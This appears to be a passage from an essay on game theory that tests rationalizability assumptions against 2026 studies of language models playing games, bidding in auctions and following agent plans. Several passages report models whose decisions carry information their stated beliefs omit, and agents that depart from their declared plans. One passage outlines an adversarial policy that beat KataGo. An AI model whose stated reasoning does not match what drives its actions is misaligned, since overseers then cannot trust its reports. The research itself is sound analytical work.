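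The probe's estimates of this probability were more accurate than the ones the models stated. Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what each model would have earned by choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate. In about 95 per cent of 1,000 games, this was more than the model's own play was worth. That figure counts even the tiny gain available to a model that gives the best option a probability of 0.99, so the size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama achieved only 34.4 per cent of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and best replies to the probe's estimate would have given it nearly all the rest.

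Because the researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, it may find information that the model never uses, rather than a belief. But the models also fell short of the best replies to their own stated probabilities, and this comparison doesn't rely on the probe. The researchers also altered the models' internal activity in the direction the probe had identified, to represent an opponent with a different strategy. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices towards the ones they make against such an opponent in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In a three-player poker game, it had almost no effect on gpt-oss.

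The action's label was part of the problem. Llama often chose the best reply with a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was labelled B. The preference for the letter A remained when the researchers listed B first.

These calculations require the experimenter to know what the player wants. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way to test stated beliefs without that knowledge. They described patients to models from several families, then asked in one conversation how likely a disease was and in another what to do. If the stated probability reflects all the information a model acts on, its decisions should not help predict who is ill once that probability is known. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a probability of 0.3 and treats a third of them. If half of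 the treated patients and a fifth of the untreated patients turn out to be ill, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

An agent that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the model shifts towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill as its stated probability of the disease rises. Across four medical settings, they found that the models' decisions contained information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities lacked, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Someone who asks one of the strongest models for its beliefs and calculates the best reply will therefore be roughly right about what it does, at least in decisions of this kind.

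The link between belief and action also looks stronger in models that reason before they answer. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed opponents. The researchers interrupted its reasoning after every sentence and recorded the probabilities it gave to each type of opponent and to each action.

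| Opponent | Model identifies it, before and after reasoning | Probability of the best action, before and after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2%, 88% | 0.27, 0.83 |
| Always defects | 91%, 96% | 0.34, 0.94 |
| Chooses at random | 0%, 26% | 0.32, 0.87 |
| Defects forever after one defection | 10%, 21% | 0.41, 0.88 |
| Tit for tat (copies the model's last move) | 49%, 51% | 0.71, 0.35 |

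The model's belief about its opponent usually settled well before its choice did. Against an opponent that always defected, the belief had settled by 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning in half of cases. Against tit for tat, the corresponding figure was 88 per cent. The choice typically settled at 98 per cent. Against most opponents, the model was also more likely to choose the best action when it had identified the opponent correctly. This does not prove that the belief produces the choice, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues claim only that the belief guides it. The model can also choose well without a correct belief when the opponent plays at random, because defecting is then the best action and the model tends to defect when it is unsure.

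In the games against tit for tat, the model went wrong mainly in its beliefs. After a few rounds of mutual defection, it increasingly believed that its opponent always defected, and defecting is the best reply to such an opponent. Tit for tat and an opponent that always defects behave identically as long as the model keeps defecting, and the model saw only the last ten rounds. So it was in much the same position as the Ann who never goes up in the two-firm game.

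The model could have tested for tit for tat by cooperating once, at fairly little risk. The prompt gave each round a 70 per cent chance of leading to another, so mutual defection from now on yields an expected 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3 points. Cooperating once loses 1 point if the opponent always defects. If the opponent is playing tit for tat, the model gets nothing this round and 3 points in every later one, for an expected total of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The test is therefore worthwhile if the model puts the probability of tit for tat above about 21 per cent. Yet in almost 95 per cent of the rounds that ended with a wrong opinion of this opponent, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

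The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Sobotka and colleagues' main tests made the models answer with a single letter. When they allowed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason, the preference for one letter mostly disappeared. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini could have improved on its play by replying to its stated beliefs in only 8.5 per cent of games with two actions, but 28.1 per cent of games with three.

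If players do not choose best replies, every version of rationalizability fails in its first round, because it cannot rule out even strategies that no belief could justify. Occasional failures do less damage, but they can still change another player's best choice. In the three-move centipede, Bob should stop as long as the probability q that Ann continues at the third move is below one third. Suppose Ann is a model that picks the better option with probability 0.95 when its label is A and 0.6 when its label is B. If "stop" is labelled A, q is 0.05 and Bob should stop. If it is labelled B, q is 0.4 and he should continue, even though the payoffs are the same.

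### Plans that look ahead

To plan optimally, a player must judge each move by what will follow it. Reasoning models often write out long sequences of possible moves, which suggests that they do this. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these sequences affect the move a model chooses. In a tournament, 27 models played four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was visible, GPT-5 converted 9,696 reasoning traces into trees of the moves and replies considered.

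The models looked only 1.8 moves ahead on average, while an earlier study estimated that people playing the same game look four to six moves ahead. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but looking further ahead had no detectable effect on winning once the researchers controlled for the number of candidate moves.

Chen and colleagues then compared several formulas for predicting the chosen move. All of them use a rule of thumb h(s) that scores a position s by its pattern of pieces. One formula ignores everything after the model's own move. Another works back from the ends of the tree as in backward induction, assuming that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the model. A third mixes the two. For a position s where the opponent moves next, the mixed value is

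V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min V(s′),

where s′ runs over the positions after the replies that the model considered, and γ is the weight on looking ahead. Suppose one move leads to a position that scores 5 but allows a reply worth −10, and another leads to a position that scores 3 and whose worst reply is worth 2. A player who works back chooses the second move. The formula favours the first whenever γ is below one seventh.

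For every model they could fit, the best value of γ was close to zero. When the first two formulas disagreed and one of them predicted the actual move, the short-sighted formula was right in 1,236 cases and the one that worked backward was right in 512. An opponent's threat is often visible on the board before the opponent carries it out, so a good rule of thumb can partly replace looking ahead. The models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats won more often.

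The researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and let them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32 to 60 per cent of cases. When the researchers put back only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate consequences, the decision changed in 2.5 to 4.5 per cent of cases. Putting back the deeper analysis as well lowered this only to between 2.1 and 3.7 per cent. The deeper analysis could still have influenced the paragraphs that were put back first. For example, one of them may contain the verdict "this move is safe", which the model reached by examining several replies.

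Chen and colleagues point out that ignoring one's own forecasts can be sensible if they are poor. A model that often mispredicts the board three moves ahead might play worse if it relied on those predictions. But if it ignored them, it would still fail optimal planning, which requires a player's plan to be the best one given her beliefs.

Without optimal planning, backward induction fails at any move whose value depends on later ones. Predictions for the last move still hold, since a short-sighted Ann at the third move of the centipede still compares 3 with 2 and stops. Bob can rely on this if he looks ahead himself. Strong rationalizability is affected more, because it depends on inferring intentions from earlier moves. In the concert game, Bob can infer from Ann's entry that she will choose C, but only if she entered with that choice in mind. If she entered because entering looked attractive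 in itself, he learns very little about what she will choose.

### Doing what one has planned

A second-price auction gives a simple test of whether models follow their plans. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best bid is what the item is worth to you. If it is worth $30 to you, bidding $25 instead doesn't lower the price you pay when you win, and you miss a gain of $3 when the highest rival bid is $27.

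Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B write a short plan before each bid, and collected 21,990 plans. When a plan named an amount, the bid matched it almost exactly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. But the plans were often poor. The most common was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids.

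This is good evidence that the model is consistent over a very short span. It wrote the plan and the bid in the same answer, with nothing happening in between, so it only had to repeat a number. A plan with several steps is harder to keep to. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gave agents a task, had them write a plan, and let them act one step at a time with the plan in view. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out all its steps in order, even if it took extra steps in between.

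| Tasks | Runs that kept to the plan, lowest and highest of the three models |
|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld) | 21.5%, 27.4% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 28.2%, 44.6% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 42.2%, 67.9% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 12.1%, 25.4% |

Agents broke long plans far more often than short ones. On WebArena, Qwen kept to 66 per cent of its shortest plans and 5 per cent of those with more than ten steps. An agent can break most of its plans even if it carries out single steps fairly reliably. DeepSeek kept to 27.4 per cent of its plans for household tasks, which had 6.2 steps on average. If it was equally likely to carry out each step, a rate of about 81 per cent per step would explain that result.

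These figures probably exaggerate the inconsistency. A plan in game theory specifies a move for every situation, while the agents wrote lists of steps. If an agent expects to find a cup in the kitchen but finds it in the hall, it should skip the trip to the kitchen, and a full plan would have specified that. Still, some departures seem to have been mistakes. When Oota and colleagues replaced the free-running agent with programs that enforced the type of plan, success rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 per cent on software repair. One of these programs tries several plans and keeps the best result, so enforcement may not account for the whole gain.

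None of this tests behaviour at points that the plan itself rules out. Suppose Ann plans "stop, then stop" and stops at once in a thousand games. Her behaviour matches her plan every time, but the games give no evidence about what she would do at the third move, and her record would be the same if she would always continue there. A player who follows her plan more reliably can even give less evidence about the rest of it, because she makes fewer mistakes that lead off the path. To test the rest of the plan, an experimenter would have to ask a model for its whole plan and then start copies of it at every turn, including those the plan avoids.

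Records like those of Oota and colleagues could also help test continuation consistency, the idea that a player who has departed from her plan will follow it from then on. Researchers could measure how often the agent carried out the remaining steps in runs where it had skipped one. If it did so about as often as in other runs, Bob could reasonably treat a departure as a one-off.

Battigalli and De Vito's theorem still gives the backward-induction path if Ann departs from her plan only at points she doesn't reach. If she also departs from it at points she does reach, only the prediction about her plan still holds, though Bob's best choice may stay the same. For example, if Ann departed from her plan at the third move as often as DeepSeek seems to skip a step, q would be about 0.19, and Bob should still stop.

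### Beliefs that change during the game

The chain rule requires players to update by Bayes' rule whenever they see something they thought possible. Sobotka and colleagues tested whether models do this by telling them that their opponent was one of two types. In one prompt, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each A should multiply the odds on the first type by 0.28 / 0.63, or about 0.44. A model that starts with even odds should give the first type a probability of 0.31 after one A and 0.16 after two.

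The researchers compared the actual changes in the models' beliefs with the correct changes, on a logarithmic scale. In Llama, the changes the probe detected were about the right size at first but later too small. By the tenth round, the correlation between actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers could test only by asking about their beliefs, showed the same decline more slowly.

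Slow updating does limited damage to the theory, because all three versions of rationalizability restrict what players are certain of, and a player who reacts too weakly still gives up a hypothesis that the evidence contradicts. Predictions that depend on intermediate probabilities are less reliable. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of players are careless and slip half the time, Bob should continue after seeing two slips. If he changes his log odds by only half as much as he should, after two slips he thinks the probability that Ann is careless is 34 per cent instead of 96, and he keeps stopping until he sees a third slip.

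Changing a belief without evidence, as Ann does in the concert game, would be a more serious violation. It would allow strategies such as "enter, then M", which every version excludes. Sobotka and colleagues' test doesn't show how models revise their beliefs after a move they had ruled out, because both types of opponent sometimes play A and sometimes B. It also doesn't test own-action independence, because that requires comparing a model's beliefs after different moves of its own.

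An experimenter could test both with fresh copies of a model. The guessing game suits own-action independence because Bob wins by choosing differently from Ann and neither sees the other's choice. The experimenter would tell one copy playing Bob that it has chosen left and another that it has chosen right, then ask each how likely Ann is to have chosen left. The answers should agree. The experimenter would have to vary the description of Ann, for example by making her a sealed envelope prepared the day before in one version and a copy of the same model in another. A difference between the answers would be superstition if Ann is an envelope, but could be a reasonable inference from similarity if she is a copy.

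A longer centipede game would be enough to test the chain rule. The prompt could describe 10,000 earlier games in which Ann always stopped immediately, then a new game in which she continues. One copy of the model would give probabilities for what she does next, and a second copy would do the same after reading the same text with one more "continue" added. If the first copy gave a second "continue" a positive probability, the second copy's probabilities should follow from the first's by Bayes' rule.

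Since stated beliefs can be incomplete, the experimenter should also let the copies choose between bets. She would need nearly 400 runs in each condition to detect, by the usual statistical standards, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in how often they pick a given bet. She would also have to repeat the whole experiment with different labels.

If models turned out to violate own-action independence, initial belief in rationality would no longer imply backward induction even in the two-firm game, because Ann could fear that going up would change how Bob thinks. The backward-induction path would still follow from the stronger assumption that players keep believing in each other's material rationality for as long as the observed moves are consistent with it.

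### Situations that training rarely reaches

People who have never reached the third move can still work out what to do there from the rules. A model may also have to rely on what it learned in training, and reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour mainly in response to situations that came up. Suppose a model learns the centipede game by playing against itself and stops with probability 0.99 at each of the first two turns. A million games then contain about 100 visits to the third move. If training raises the probability of stopping to 0.999, the next million games contain about one. The model may have learned to stop at the third move early in training, when it still got there often. Later training can change that behaviour as a side effect, and hardly any games would then reach the third move to correct it.

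Go programs provide the best-known evidence that behaviour off the usual path of play can matter. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of their games. The opponent did not play Go well by ordinary standards, but won by leading KataGo into unusual positions where it made serious blunders. Versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack still had the underlying weakness.

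The Go result concerns positions that a strong opponent would normally avoid, whereas Ann herself avoids reaching the third move in her plan "stop, then stop". In both cases, a player who plays well elsewhere may still play badly there. This affects backwards rationalizability most, because it assumes that players choose well from any point onwards, however they got there. The backward-induction path may survive if nobody leaves it, but not if Bob discovers that Ann plays badly after an odd move. Initial rationalizability is affected less, since it already allows a surprised player to expect almost anything, including that the other player is about to blunder.

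### The same situation in different words

A strategy cannot depend on whether stopping is labelled A or B, because the labels give no information about the game. Llama prefers the option labelled A, so no single strategy describes how it plays.

Zhu and colleagues found larger effects when they changed the explanation of the auction but kept the rules. Bids were $3.20 away from the item's value on average. Adding a reminder that a bid determines whether you win, and not what you pay, reduced this to $1.95. Explaining what happens after winning and after losing reduced it to $1.29. Each reduction is significant on its own (p = 0.015 and 0.017), but not quite after correcting for all 20 wording changes tested. Asking the models to think about the other bidders moved their bids $0.76 further from the item's value on average. A player who fully understood the rules would have bid the same without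 these additions.

The researchers also replaced the sealed bid with a rising price, where each bidder repeatedly decides whether to stay in. Bidders don't learn when others drop out, so a sealed bid is equivalent to choosing in advance the price at which to leave. The sealed bid therefore applies the strategy method, and the rising price applies direct response, to the same auction. The table shows how far the average bid was from the item's value.

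| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

For GPT-4o and Gemma, the difference is several dollars on items worth $24.50 on average, so their sealed bids are a very poor forecast of when they would leave a rising auction. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that make mistakes. They report that more capable models bid close to the item's value anyway, so the wording can have little effect on them. Some changes of wording also had little effect on the weaker models. When Sobotka and colleagues renamed the actions or presented their game as a business decision, the models' beliefs about the opponent mostly stayed about as accurate.

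A theorist can restore a single strategy by treating the wording as part of what the player knows, so that each prompt becomes a separate information set. The theorems then apply again, but Bob has to know which prompt Ann received. If he doesn't, he can run her under several wordings and rely only on what she does under all of them. In the three-move centipede, her choice can vary between runs, as long as the probability of her continuing stays below one third whatever the options are called.
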